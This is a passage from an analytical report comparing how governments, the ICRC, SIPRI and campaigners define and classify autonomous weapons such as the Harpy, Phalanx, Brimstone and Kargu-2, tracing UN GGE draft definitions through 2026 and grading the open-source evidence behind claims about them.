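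The comparison is convincing when a pilot marks a clearly visible tank a few hundred metres away, but less so when the pilot marks a person, the automatic flight lasts for minutes, or the software may drift to another object. Ukrainian and Russian troops also launch thousands of drones a day, whereas a jet's crew fires a few expensive missiles after long training. An error rate that seems tolerable for a rarely used missile could cause many more wrongful deaths in a weapon this common.

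Bode and Watts also hesitate to call a loitering munition an autonomous weapon when a person approves the strike, but they want states to prohibit machine learning in its targeting functions because it could make attacks harder to predict and explain. In related recommendations, they list tracking alongside identifying and selecting targets. If tracking counts as a targeting function, their proposed ban could cover The Fourth Law's module, which uses a neural network to keep the outline of a marked target accurate. Otherwise, it would apply mainly to software that recognises or selects targets.

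A ban that included tracking would be hard to justify only by a lack of human choice, since a pilot has chosen the target. A better argument is that users cannot easily foresee when learned tracking will fail, but that could also justify requiring testing and a working abort command instead of a ban.

Testing is difficult because developers keep changing the software. CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain their models to keep up with decoys and camouflage, and Tsvok says AI systems need constant updates. Article 36 calls for a new legal review whenever a weapon's software changes. In this war, that could mean reviewing the same drone repeatedly, and an army under attack is unlikely to wait for a slow review. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the head of The Fourth Law, has called for standard benchmarks to measure how AI drones perform in battle. These would help reviewers only if they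 recorded attacks on the wrong object as well as successful hits.

The ICRC's proposed rules separate the functions more clearly. Its ban on autonomous weapons that target people would rule out free search for infantry, but would not cover a drone that only follows a soldier whom a pilot has marked. Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser, told UNITED24 Media that there is "a need, clearly, for clarity" about such weapons. The reasons Stop Killer Robots once gave for accepting the Phalanx count against free search, because a drone such as the V2U moves through uncontrolled surroundings, attacks more than munitions, and has no human who can override it.

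Ukraine's rules appear to take a similar position. According to UNITED24 Media, the defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stages. Yet the same article reports that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons, and Fedorov has acknowledged the tests in Crimea. The ministry may exempt tests, or it may interpret "fully autonomous" narrowly. It matters just as much how close the drone must be for an attack to count as in its "final stages". If the pilot verifies the target when the drone is three kilometres away, rather than 100 metres, the target could surrender in the two minutes before impact without the pilot seeing it.

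## Why do states, the ICRC, SIPRI and campaigners classify the same weapon differently?

Ukraine's rules depend on what its defence ministry means by "fully autonomous", and other governments' positions also depend on definitions. The Phalanx is the clearest example. Nobody seriously disputes that in automatic mode it finds, tracks and fires at missiles without operator input. The United States describes it as autonomous, but Britain told the GGE in 2018 that it does not select targets. Both countries' navies use the gun, so their disagreement is over how to define these terms.

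### Britain's demanding definition

The British Ministry of Defence set a very demanding standard for autonomy in its 2011 doctrine note and kept it in a 2017 update. An autonomous system had to understand higher-level intent, perceive its surroundings and choose a course of action from several alternatives. The ministry called a machine "automated" if it only followed preset rules in response to its sensors.

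Suppose a commander orders a ship's gun to protect a convoy without provoking a neutral country. To be autonomous under the British definition, the gun would have to work out what might provoke that country, and perhaps hold its fire against an aircraft that met all its firing criteria. The Phalanx only checks how an object is moving. The Harpy and Brimstone compare signals or shapes with a stored profile, and neither understands why its users want a target destroyed. The British definition therefore excluded every weapon in service.

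In April 2018 Britain applied similar reasoning to the Phalanx. As Sari recounts, it told the GGE that such systems can detect a target using parameters set by their controller, but cannot both detect and select one by their own reasoning. The next day it distinguished the two functions morally as well as technically, treating automated detection as acceptable but suggesting that automated selection might not be.

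This position is coherent if "select" means reasoning about what to attack and why, because the people who set the gun's parameters did that reasoning. It is less convincing when several missiles approach at once. The gun may detect them all, but it has to fire at one first, and nobody on the ship chooses which. Britain could reply that the gun follows a priority rule that people wrote. By that reasoning, however, the Harpy does not select its targets either, and hardly any machine could.

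### British policy up to the 2026 investment plan

Britain has since joined other states in describing autonomous weapons by their functions. Sari lists GGE papers from 2022 and 2023 that Britain sponsored with the United States and others. These papers refer to identifying, selecting and engaging targets.

British policy has used several phrases for the human role. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, quotes the Ministry of Defence's AI policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, which calls for meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement", and a November 2024 ministry publication, which requires "appropriate human oversight". In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons*, the government promised to explain further what context-appropriate involvement means.

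According to the same answer, Britain decides whether a particular weapon is acceptable by having serving military lawyers review whether forces can use it lawfully. Their assessment informs the instructions for its use. A new missile needs this review whatever anyone calls it, so Britain's classification matters less for approving weapons than for negotiating treaties.

The prime minister launched the Defence Investment Plan on 30 June 2026, according to the UK government's *UK drone transformation to strengthen Armed Forces*. *The Defence Investment Plan* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2026) commits over £5 billion to autonomous systems over four years. The money will pay for minehunting systems, early work on autonomous jets, and up to 24 armed autonomous drones to fly alongside Apache helicopters. The ministry also wants swarms of AI-enabled uncrewed systems.

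This plan uses "autonomous" much more loosely than the old doctrine did. The ministry applies the word to everything from minehunters to fighter jets, and often pairs it with "uncrewed". Few if any of these machines would have met the 2017 standard.

The plan's chapter on the armed forces, which covers AI, drones and munitions, does not define an autonomous weapon or specify who must approve a target. The ministry promises "clear policy frameworks" for the responsible use of AI, and gives its new Uncrewed Systems Centre a leading role in regulating autonomy. MiGFlug's *The UK’s Drones Won’t Always Ask Permission to Fire*, an article on an aviation website, reports that under the plan some weapons will make targeting decisions without a human authorising each strike, but the chapter contains no such statement. Buying armed autonomous drones does not show that they will strike without approval,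 because a drone can fly itself and still wait for a person to approve its target.

The UK Ministry of Defence page for the plan now marks it as a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government, so a later government will probably be responsible for the promised frameworks.

### "Identify", "select" and "engage"

GGE delegates broadly agree that to engage a target is to use force against it. They disagree about the other two verbs. Sari finds at least five meanings of "identify" in their discussions:

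- detecting that an object is there
- confirming that an object is the particular target a person chose earlier
- matching an object to a stored target profile
- deciding before launch what belongs in that profile
- judging that an object is legally a military objective

The Phalanx detects objects and matches their movement to a profile. A Brimstone fired at a designated tank may only need to find that tank again. People write the profiles for both weapons, and neither weapon makes a legal judgement. Two people who agree on every technical detail can therefore give opposite answers to the question "Can it identify targets?" if they mean different things by "identify".

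"Select" has a broad and a narrow meaning. In its older wording, the ICRC used it broadly, so that selecting a target included identifying it. In the narrow sense, it covers only the decision to attack one thing rather than another. Sari points out that Additional Protocol I uses the verb narrowly in its rule on choosing between military objectives that attackers have already identified.

Classification can also depend on whether a definition joins its verbs with "and" or "or". Suppose the Phalanx identifies and engages targets but, as Britain said, does not select them. A definition covering weapons that "identify, select and engage" would exclude it because it performs only two of the three functions, while one covering weapons that "identify and/or select, and engage" would include it.

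If the definition said "identify, select or engage", a weapon would have to perform only one of these functions by itself to meet it. The definition could then cover a missile that homes in on a tank the pilot has chosen, since the missile carries out the final attack by itself. States that own such missiles therefore have good reason to argue over whether the definition uses "and" or "or".

The GGE's first formally agreed conclusion on the subject, in 2019, joined the functions with "or". Sari notes that some delegates nevertheless cited it in early 2025 as authority for "and". The 2023 draft articles from seven states, including Britain and the United States, also use both words, with "and" in the preamble and "or" in a later article.

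### How the rolling text changed

Under the mandate quoted by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the GGE is to draft elements of an instrument by consensus, without deciding beforehand whether it will be binding. The chair records progress in a rolling text. The first draft in the table is from November 2024. An earlier version, from August 2024, also covered systems that only support identifying, selecting or engaging a target, which could have included a lot of military software.

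| Draft | What the weapon can do | Effect on the definition |
|---|---|---|
| 8 November 2024 | "Identify and/or select, and engage" a target | A weapon that identifies and engages is covered even if it does not select |
| 12 May 2025 | "Select and engage" a target | The result depends on whether "select" includes identifying |
| 18 December 2025 | "Identify, select, and engage" a target | All three functions are needed, but a weapon stays covered if a person sets the target's parameters |
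| 5 June 2026 | "Identify, select, and engage" a target | As in December, but a weapon is excluded if personnel determine the specific target or group |

The chair explained that the May 2025 version was not meant to narrow the definition, because "select" already included identification. Many delegations liked the shorter wording because it left fewer loopholes. Others replied that identifying and selecting are different stages of targeting, and feared that merging them would make it harder to distinguish autonomous weapons from weapons the GGE was not discussing.

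The argument peaked in September 2025. *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, a list kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, includes revisions of the definition from 3 and 4 September and a paper from the chair on the critical functions from 5 September.

Sari traces the compromise to the ICRC, which proposed restoring "identify" but defining it as scanning the surroundings and matching a person or object to a stored profile. The ICRC also proposed a clause to keep a weapon covered even if a person had set its targets or their parameters. The proposal reversed the ICRC's earlier practice of treating identification as part of selection. But the definition would have stayed broad, since the Phalanx, the Harpy and a Brimstone searching an area all scan and match in this way.

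States adopted only part of this package in the December draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). They kept the extra verb and a version of the protective clause but left out the definition of "identify", which let each government go back to its preferred meaning of the word.

The GGE's official subject includes the word "lethal", but the December draft also says that a weapon is not excluded merely because people can use it without causing loss of life. This answers a possible argument that a Phalanx is not a lethal weapon because it normally shoots at missiles with nobody on board.

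At the GGE's March 2026 session, some delegations welcomed the three verbs. Others warned that the draft could still cover fire-and-forget and homing missiles, which armed forces already use and can use lawfully. The draft was changed on 5 March to exclude cases in which someone "chooses the specific target(s)". The June version refers to "the specific target or group of targets".

### Which weapons would the June draft exclude?

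Under subparagraph 1A, a weapon is still autonomous if people determine "a set of potential targets". It is excluded if the personnel planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group. Whether a weapon is covered may therefore depend on how a set of potential targets is distinguished from a specific group.

A Harpy sent to attack any listed radar in an area would clearly be covered, as would a Brimstone searching an area for any armoured vehicle. A Brimstone following a laser to a marked vehicle clearly would not be. The Sebha salvo would probably be excluded, because the RAF had already located the group of vehicles.

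The Phalanx appears to be covered, since nobody chooses which incoming missile it will shoot. A navy could argue that a salvo already visible on the ship's radar is a specific group, but this argument fails if the crew switched the gun to automatic before the salvo appeared. As a last line of defence, the gun is most useful when it is switched to automatic in advance.

The exclusion could also apply to weapons that few people would compare to an ordinary homing missile. If the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia counts as a specific target, the definition might not cover the Russian drone sent there, even though nobody could supervise it.

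An excluded weapon would still have to comply with the law of war, but not with any extra measures that applied only to autonomous weapons. The December draft of the GGE on LAWS lists several, including limits on target types, area, duration and the number of attacks. It also calls for a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism that makes it destroy or disable itself.

The June wording closely resembles the American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. Under both, a missile's status depends on how a crew uses it. A treaty could regulate that use, but an inspector who found such a missile in a warehouse could not tell which rules would apply.

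### The American argument about homing munitions

In a GGE paper of 2 September 2025, *The Autonomy Aspect of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the United States argued for excluding homing munitions. The paper, as quoted by Sari, describes an autonomous weapon as one that can, after activation, "initiate and execute all actions necessary to engage the target" without an operator. A missile that locks on after launch could seem to fit that description, but the United States argues that the operator generally fires it expecting it to find the target he or she intends to strike.

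This is a good argument when a pilot fires at a particular tank, because the pilot has chosen the target and the seeker makes a hit more likely. It also explains why the timing of the lock should not decide how a missile is classified. Locking on two seconds after launch rather than two seconds before does not necessarily leave the operator with less choice.

The American argument is weaker when the operator's expectation is vague. A crew firing into an area may expect the missile to find "a tank", and a Harpy's users expect it to find "a radar". If that were enough, the exclusion would cover nearly every weapon that searches for a type of target. The operator must expect it to find a particular object or a known group, so the argument supports excluding some uses of a missile but not every use of that model.

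The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots can accept a broad definition because they would ban only some of the weapons it covers and regulate the rest. Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty to cover weapons that apply force on the basis of sensor data. A state can therefore agree that the treaty covers a missile without admitting that the missile is unacceptable.

States with large missile stocks have reason to be cautious, since negotiators can tighten rules after agreeing on their scope. But the measures in the December draft would require little of Brimstone's users, who already limit the search area and target type. The lack of a recall order would not necessarily break the draft rule either, which allows self-destruction as an alternative to deactivation.

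### What the 2026 meetings decided

The expert group adopted a heavily watered-down report in September 2026, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The CCW's review conference followed in November. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), but the CCW works by consensus, so even a large majority could not start treaty negotiations.

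Løvold, who plainly favours a treaty, says the proposals grew weaker over the final night. By about two in the morning, states were considering a plan to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. The conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument, without settling whether it would be binding. The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that the experts will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

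Løvold reports no decision on subparagraph 1A at either meeting. The June wording is a draft, so nobody can cite it as an agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. The December draft opens with the understanding that there is no consensus on any part of the text until there is consensus on all of it, so even wording that states accepted provisionally can change.

### China, Russia and Israel

China proposed a very narrow definition of a lethal autonomous weapon in a 2018 working paper for the GGE. A weapon would need all five basic characteristics: it is lethal, operates without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, has indiscriminate effects, and learns in a way that can take it beyond human expectations. The original Harpy, which China owns, might meet the condition that nobody can stop it, but it does not learn.

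In its GGE papers, Russia has described autonomous weapons as uncrewed systems, other than munitions, that carry out combat or support missions without any operator involvement. The exception for munitions would exclude Brimstone in any mode, and probably the Harpy too, since it destroys itself in striking its target. The V2U drone would raise the same question because it is also expendable.

Israel has emphasised in its statements to the GGE that human judgement is part of any use of such weapons. This position concerns how people use them and doesn't establish whether the Harpy is autonomous after launch.

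### The labels side by side

In the table, "stated" means the assessor applied the description to the weapon or its class. "Inferred" means the description follows from the assessor's definition and how the weapon works.

| Assessor | Harpy | Phalanx in automatic mode | Brimstone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2018 | Not autonomous (inferred) | Detects targets but does not select them (stated) | Not autonomous (inferred) |
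| United States | Autonomous (inferred) | Autonomous (stated) and operator-supervised (inferred) | Semi-autonomous against a chosen vehicle or group, autonomous when searching for a type (inferred) |
| ICRC | Autonomous (inferred) | Autonomous (inferred) | Autonomous when it searches an area (inferred) |
| SIPRI (Boulanin and Verbruggen) | Operates in complete autonomy (stated) | Automatic, with human supervision (stated) | Autonomous in selecting targets (stated) |
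| Human Rights Watch | Human out of the loop (inferred) | Human on the loop (inferred) | Human in the loop with laser guidance, unclear when it searches (inferred) |
| Stop Killer Robots | Within a treaty's scope (inferred) | Seems to be under meaningful human control (stated), but within a treaty's scope (inferred) | Within a treaty's scope when it searches (inferred) |
| China | Not a lethal autonomous weapon (inferred) | Not a lethal autonomous weapon (inferred) | Not a lethal autonomous weapon (inferred) |
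| Russia | Probably excluded as a munition (inferred) | Excluded because a crew operates it (inferred) | Excluded as a munition (inferred) |
| GGE draft, June 2026 | Covered when sent to find any listed radar (inferred) | Covered (inferred) | Covered only if nobody determined the specific target or group (inferred) |

Britain, China and Russia exclude all three weapons from their definitions of autonomous weapons. Britain required a weapon to be capable of understanding, China requires the ability to learn, among other things, and Russia excludes munitions and any weapon with operator involvement. Assessors who consider only how a weapon selects and engages targets agree on how to classify the Harpy. They find Brimstone harder to classify because how much of the target selection it does depends on how its crew uses it.

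SIPRI's label for Brimstone is the least reliable of those marked "stated", because Boulanin and Verbruggen applied it to a version that also has laser guidance. Most of the other entries are inferences, so a government could dispute them by interpreting its own definition differently.

### Do interests explain the labels?

A government that owns a weapon has a reason to choose a definition that excludes it. Britain uses both Phalanx and Brimstone, and its old definition let it reject "killer robots" in 2013 without giving up either. China's definition excludes the Harpys it has bought, and Russia's might exclude drones it is using in Ukraine.

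Ownership explains the US position less well. The United States built the Phalanx, has used it for decades and calls it autonomous. The label has little effect on the US Navy because the Pentagon exempts ship defences, but a treaty might not. A government's position may therefore depend more on the consequences of a label than on whether it owns the weapon.

National interests may also explain why the United States wants homing missiles excluded from a treaty, but it did not invent the distinction for that purpose, since the Pentagon's own policy already treated many of these missiles as semi-autonomous. The US argument that a person has chosen the target is also sound for many missile attacks, regardless of those interests.

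A narrow definition has a disadvantage for the country that adopts it, because it excludes enemies' weapons as well. Under Britain's old definition, a Russian drone that searched a town for people to attack would not count as autonomous unless it understood higher-level intent. British diplomats could still call the attack unlawful, but they could not object to the drone as an autonomous weapon.

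Campaigners have interests too, and these conflict. Calling more existing weapons autonomous makes it easier to show that the problem is real, but demanding a ban on the Phalanx would alienate navies that rely on it and governments whose support campaigners need. It was therefore convenient for Stop Killer Robots to accept the Phalanx in 2020, though the campaign also gave reasons that others could check.

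The ICRC owns no weapons, but it still has an interest in how broadly autonomous weapons are defined. Its work is to protect people in war, and a loophole threatens that work more than an unnecessary rule does. This helps explain why it prefers a broad definition, but doesn't show that the definition is wrong.

Asking whether an assessor would give an enemy's weapon the same label is a fairer test than looking for motives. The United States could apply its argument about homing munitions to the drone in Zaporizhzhia. The drone's operators expected it to strike a particular petrol station, much as a pilot expects a missile to strike a particular tank. If American officials accepted that reasoning for their own missiles but rejected it for the Russian drone, they would need to identify a difference other than who launched it. They might cite the software's selection of a propane tank within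 the station, although a Brimstone fired at a known group of vehicles also selects which one to hit.

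## How far can manufacturers' claims and open sources support a verdict?

An assessor can't fairly apply any definition of an autonomous weapon without knowing what the weapon did in an attack. Often only its makers and users know that, so public assessments rely heavily on advertising and news reports. These sources are usually enough to establish what a weapon can do, but they are much weaker evidence of how soldiers use it.

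### What the surveys relied on

Watts and Bode based their catalogue of loitering munitions on manufacturers' marketing, defence ministries' press releases and fact sheets, news reports, earlier catalogues, and social media posts by people who analyse public images. They warn that they have neither used the weapons nor watched anyone test them.

Boulanin and Verbruggen aimed for three independent sources on each system in SIPRI's dataset, and even used YouTube videos, but they struggled to find or verify the facts about many systems. Some sources gave few details, and others may have been biased or badly translated.

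Individual catalogue entries can rest on very few sources. Watts and Bode take much of their Harpy entry from the manufacturer's product page, including its range, its endurance and the description of human control. For the Chien Hsiang, a Taiwanese munition that also hunts radars, they write that it could "possibly" operate without a human in the loop. Both footnotes for this part of the entry lead to the same news article. Anyone who copies the entry may leave out the word "possibly".

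### What a brochure can show

The Kargu, a small Turkish attack drone that one person can operate, is a good example of what manufacturers publish. *KARGU*, the current brochure from its maker, STM, gives a flight time of up to 30 minutes, a cruising speed of 72 km/h and a range of 6.5 or 10 kilometres. STM also advertises functions for aborting a mission and returning home. These details help answer the questions about area, duration and stopping an attack.

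The 10-kilometre range given for the Kargu depends on which antenna the ground station uses, so it seems to measure how far the radio link reaches. A drone flying at 72 km/h could cover 36 kilometres in 30 minutes. An assessor who wants to know where a Kargu might go without a link should start from 36 kilometres, not 10.

Manufacturers also make mistakes. STM's product page for the KARGU drone gives its maximum dive speed as about 150 kilometres per second, while the brochure gives 150 kilometres per hour. That error is obvious, but one about an attack mode would be much harder to notice.

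Open sources rarely contain the other facts that a control assessment needs:

- the mode soldiers used in a particular attack
- their rules of engagement
- how well the operators understood the weapon
- how often the software picks the wrong object
- which signals or shapes are in the target library

Armed forces have good reason to keep most of this secret, since disclosing it would help an enemy. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that the target-ranking rules for Brimstone and the Naval Strike Missile are classified. They also found little about the doctrine for using active protection systems. Manufacturers could publish error rates, but a low rate on a test range would not show how the weapon performs on a crowded road.

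### Did a Kargu-2 attack people by itself in Libya?

The best-known claim about the Kargu comes from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which investigates violations of the arms embargo on that country. The panel wrote that when forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar retreated from Tripoli in 2020, uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" and other loitering munitions hunted down and remotely engaged convoys and the retreating troops. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

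The passage establishes less than it seems to. The word "or" leaves open which weapons carried out the attacks. The sentence about connectivity describes how people had programmed the weapons, not what happened in any particular strike. The panel does not give a date or place for any Kargu-2 attack, or identify a victim.

The sentence about connectivity may not refer to the Kargu-2 alone. The panel's list of weapons that reached the same side includes a Harpy, which searches for targets and attacks them without a link to an operator. The description could therefore be accurate for a Harpy even if it is wrong for the Kargu-2, although the panel does not say whether anyone used a Harpy during the retreat.

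The source of the claim is also unclear. Trimble reported in *UN*, a 2021 Aviation Week article, that the panel attributed it in a footnote to a single confidential source. But the footnote follows the next sentence, which is about the jamming of Haftar's drones. The panel may have meant the footnote to cover the whole passage. If not, it gave no source for the claim about autonomy.

The panel documented other matters much more thoroughly. For one ship suspected of carrying weapons to Tripoli, it published tracking data, a fuel receipt, photographs and a summary of testimony from three crew members. The panel's job was to establish who had broken the embargo, and it held Turkey responsible for transferring the Kargu-2. That finding did not depend on how the drone chose its targets, which may explain why the panel wrote so little about its targeting.

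### How the claim became more certain

Few people noticed the passage until late May 2021, when the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published an article about it by the drone researcher Zak Kallenborn. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) then opened by stating flatly that a drone able to select its own targets had "attacked soldiers", but qualified this in the next paragraph, which began "If confirmed".

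George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021) went further, referring in its first sentence to "a drone that autonomously attacked soldiers". But in the same article Kallenborn, the university's own expert, said, "We don't know if the weapon was used autonomously to attack people".

Editorji, an Indian news site, later reported that a drone in a "highly efficient autonomous mode" had attacked one soldier. It cited a Bulgarian military news site, which had cited the UN. The panel's account of the retreat does not include that phrase or mention a lone soldier.

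Even careful readers seem to have misread the panel's report. A news analysis reprinted in the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* correctly noted that the panel had not said outright that autonomous weapons killed anyone. But it also reported that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the drone attacks. In the panel's text, those words come right after a mention of Pantsir air defence systems and seem to describe the loss of those vehicles.

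Other analysts were similarly cautious. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in a New York Times article that the AI Incident Database has copied, said the panel had not explained how independently the drone acted or how much human oversight it had. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis from the Lieber Institute, found that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed people.

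According to UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, most definitions would count the drones as autonomous weapons if they could carry out every step of an attack and tell targets apart by subtle features, as STM claimed. If they only locked onto objects and followed them, they were closer to existing homing missiles. Witnesses on the ground could not have told which was the case, because a drone that chooses its own target looks the same as one flown by a pilot.

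### How STM's description changed

In 2021 Trimble reported that STM's website described how the Kargu-2 operated in an autonomous mode. TurDef, a Turkish defence news site, repeated a description attributed to STM, in which the drone used machine learning "to select and engage targets".

After the UN report attracted attention, STM denied that the drone attacked by itself. Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that an operator has to press a button, according to EurAsian Times. On its current product page, STM describes the strike as "fully performed by the operator", although the page's web address still contains the word "autonomous".

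STM still uses the word "autonomous" in its marketing. In a 2025 press release about a Kargu that detects radio signals, STM quoted Güleryüz calling it "a fully autonomous, smart electronic warfare solution". According to STM's brochure, this version finds the source of a signal autonomously, but a person controls the attack. As with Brimstone, the word "autonomous" is not a reliable guide to human control.

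The new wording does not show whether STM changed the drone. The company may have removed an attack mode, left it in place and stopped advertising it, or originally exaggerated the drone's abilities. UNIDIR warns that defence companies' grand claims about artificial intelligence are often not credible.

İsmail Demir, who headed Turkey's defence procurement agency, revealed more. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, he denied that the drone had attacked autonomously but added, "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field." That admission is useful evidence because it did not help his denial. However, his assurances about human control referred to the Turkish armed forces' procedures, while the panel was describing an offensive by Libyan forces whom Turkey supported.

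### Two South Korean sentry guns

Sources disagree about whether one South Korean sentry gun, Samsung's SGR-A1, can fire without a human command. For another, DODAAM's Super aEgis II, the uncertainty is about which mode its owners use.

Human Rights Watch (2012) described the SGR-A1 sentry gun as able to fire "if a human grants the command". Velez-Green (2015), in *The South Korean Sentry*, wrote that reliable reports indicated it could select and engage targets by itself while an operator supervised. One of his main sources was a 2007 interview with Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team that built the gun. Yoo said that "the ultimate decision about shooting should be made by a human, not the robot".

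Velez-Green took this to mean that the robot could make the decision but ought not to. Yoo's words fit equally well if his team had deliberately built the robot without that ability. Velez-Green also cites a university report for the US Office of Naval Research, the roboticist Ronald Arkin, a Red Cross journal and several news organisations, but he does not explain how any of them knew what the robot could do.

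Samsung consistently denied that the gun could fire by itself. It told Popular Science in 2007 that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button, and a spokesman said in 2010 that the robots could not fire automatically. Velez-Green concluded that nobody could be sure whether this was true, partly because Samsung and South Korea could not have admitted to an autonomous mode even if the gun had one.

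The sources disagree even on where the gun was used. Velez-Green wrote that several working units were in the Demilitarized Zone between North and South Korea. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that South Korea never fielded it there because the armistice forbids weapons in the zone, and that the army tried it in Afghanistan and Iraq. But one of the articles they cite for those trials is headlined "Machine gun-toting robots deployed on DMZ".

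The gun's location matters for a verdict on human control. Velez-Green argues that the gun poses little danger to civilians because there are none in the zone, so anyone it detects is probably a combatant. That argument would not apply to a base in Iraq where civilians lived nearby.

The Super aEgis II is easier to classify because DODAAM openly offers modes with and without a human command to fire, including one that nobody supervises. The company said that every customer had chosen to require the command, but this is harder to check, and Boulanin and Verbruggen cite only a 2015 BBC article for it.

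StrategyPage (2020), a military news site, reported that customers can have most of the Super aEgis II's safety features changed so that the software controls the firing. It was unclear whether the gun had ever shot anyone in that mode. Even if DODAAM was right in 2015, a customer could have changed the settings since then. An assessor can therefore be fairly confident that the gun can fire without a human command, but not that its owners always require one.

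### What each source has to gain

A manufacturer may exaggerate autonomy to impress buyers and play it down when critics complain. DODAAM had reason to do both, because its customers wanted an advanced weapon but worried about its mistakes. Armed forces benefit from keeping their own weapons' settings secret and publicising an enemy's recklessness. Ukraine, for example, has an interest in showing that Russian drones kill without supervision. Campaigners and journalists tend to choose striking cases, and researchers have some interest in showing that their subject is urgent.

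A source with a motive to make a claim may still be telling the truth, so it is more useful to ask whether the source would have said the same thing if the facts were different. Samsung would probably have denied that the SGR-A1 could fire by itself even if it could, so the denial is weak evidence. A brochure that calls a drone intelligent adds little for the same reason.

Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight. Human Rights Watch was campaigning against fully autonomous weapons, and calling the SGR-A1 one of them would have made its case more dramatic. Instead, it called the gun a "precursor" and mentioned the human command to fire. That description is unlikely to be a campaigner's exaggeration, but it does not prove that the gun needed a human command, since Human Rights Watch may have relied on Samsung's account.

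### When several sources are really one

Participants at the ICRC's 2016 meeting were told that nobody had reported civilian casualties from Israel's Trophy system. Boulanin and Verbruggen later wrote for SIPRI that Trophy had reportedly caused none during the 2014 conflict in Gaza, but their footnote leads back to the report of the same meeting. The ICRC and SIPRI reports are therefore not independent sources for this claim.

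Suppose a source is twice as likely to report an autonomous mode when a weapon has one as when it doesn't. One such report doubles the odds that the mode exists, and three independent reports multiply the odds by eight (2 × 2 × 2). If the second and third reports were copied from the first, the three together only double the odds.

Automated summaries could make this problem worse. The OECD's *AI-Powered KARGU Drones Deployed and Exported for Lethal Military Use* (2025) describes the Kargu as "capable of lethal strikes without direct human control", whereas STM described it as "operating completely under the control of the operator" in a press release about its armour-piercing warhead. The OECD marks its text as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat it as the organisation's official view. A future cataloguer could still easily cite the OECD as an independent authority for a claim that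 nobody there had investigated.

Researchers can check a claim by following each citation back to someone who examined the weapon, saw the records or took part in the attack. For the Kargu-2 in Libya, the citations lead back only to a sentence from the UN panel, which the panel did not explain.

### Better evidence

Some kinds of evidence come closer to what people and machines did in an attack. None covers everything an assessor needs to know.

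| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Examination of a recovered weapon | Whether it carried a radio, a camera or recognition software | It does not show what orders the operators had, and the examiner may be their enemy |
| Test report | How often the weapon hit the right object in stated conditions | Testers may record hits but not how often the weapon would attack a bus |
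| Accident inquiry | The mode, the time available and what the crew believed | It covers only failures, and armed forces often investigate themselves |
| Parliamentary answer | What the government says its rules are | The wording may be vague, and crews may not follow the rules |
| Interviews with operators | How people use the weapon and what training they had | Operators may keep secrets or misremember, and they see only part of a war |

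Accident inquiries are especially useful for judging human control. The inquiries into the Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns established how long the crews had to decide, what their screens showed and why they fired, details that no manufacturer's brochure would contain. Parliamentary answers can be much vaguer, as Britain's 2014 statement about authorising Phalanx was.

UNIDIR warns that even taking a weapon apart will not always show what it can do, although recovered weapons seem the most objective evidence. A missing radio is easier to interpret than software, but it does not show how a drone such as the V2U found its target.

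### A scale for the evidence

An assessor can grade the evidence for a claim on a simple scale:

1. **Strong:** someone without a stake in the answer has examined direct evidence of the event, such as wreckage, system logs or orders.
2. **Good:** an interested party has examined direct evidence, or two independent witnesses agree.
3. **Limited:** the claim depends on one interested party's word, such as a manufacturer's brochure or denial.
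4. **Weak:** the claim is an inference, or nobody can trace where it came from.

A claim's grade does not rise when other sources merely repeat it. The grade applies only to that claim as precisely worded, not to everything said about the weapon.

| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No operator was in contact with the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia | 2 | Ukrainian specialists examined the drones' equipment and code, but Ukraine has a stake in the answer |
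| The original Harpy can attack a radar without anyone's approval | 3 | The surveys rely largely on the manufacturer and trade press |
| A Kargu-2 selected and attacked people by itself in Libya | 4 | The UN panel described the programming without a clear source and identified no such attack |

The evidence about Zaporizhzhia would reach the top grade if an independent expert examined the drone that killed the civilians and confirmed that it had no radio.

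The evidence that the Kargu-2 was used in Libya is much stronger than the evidence that software chose its targets and that people died as a result. The panel dated its identification of the drone in Libya to 27 May 2020 and named the country that supplied it. Kallenborn considered it clear that someone had used the drone in the conflict.

The Harpy's grade may seem low for such a widely accepted claim because the scale measures how well outsiders have checked a claim, not how likely it is to be true. Several air forces have bought the Harpy and would probably have noticed if it could not find radars by itself, so the manufacturer's account is a reasonable basis for classifying the weapon. But the account cannot be used to judge whether a particular air force kept enough control over an attack, because that depends on decisions the manufacturer does not make.

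## Do assessors agree once they are asked the same question?

Two assessors with the same evidence can reach different verdicts on a weapon because they are answering different questions. Comparing their answers one question at a time shows how much they actually disagree. Agreement might be highest about what a weapon does, lower about what to call it, and lowest about whether people have enough control over it, since describing a weapon takes less judgement than approving of it.

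### Counting the published verdicts

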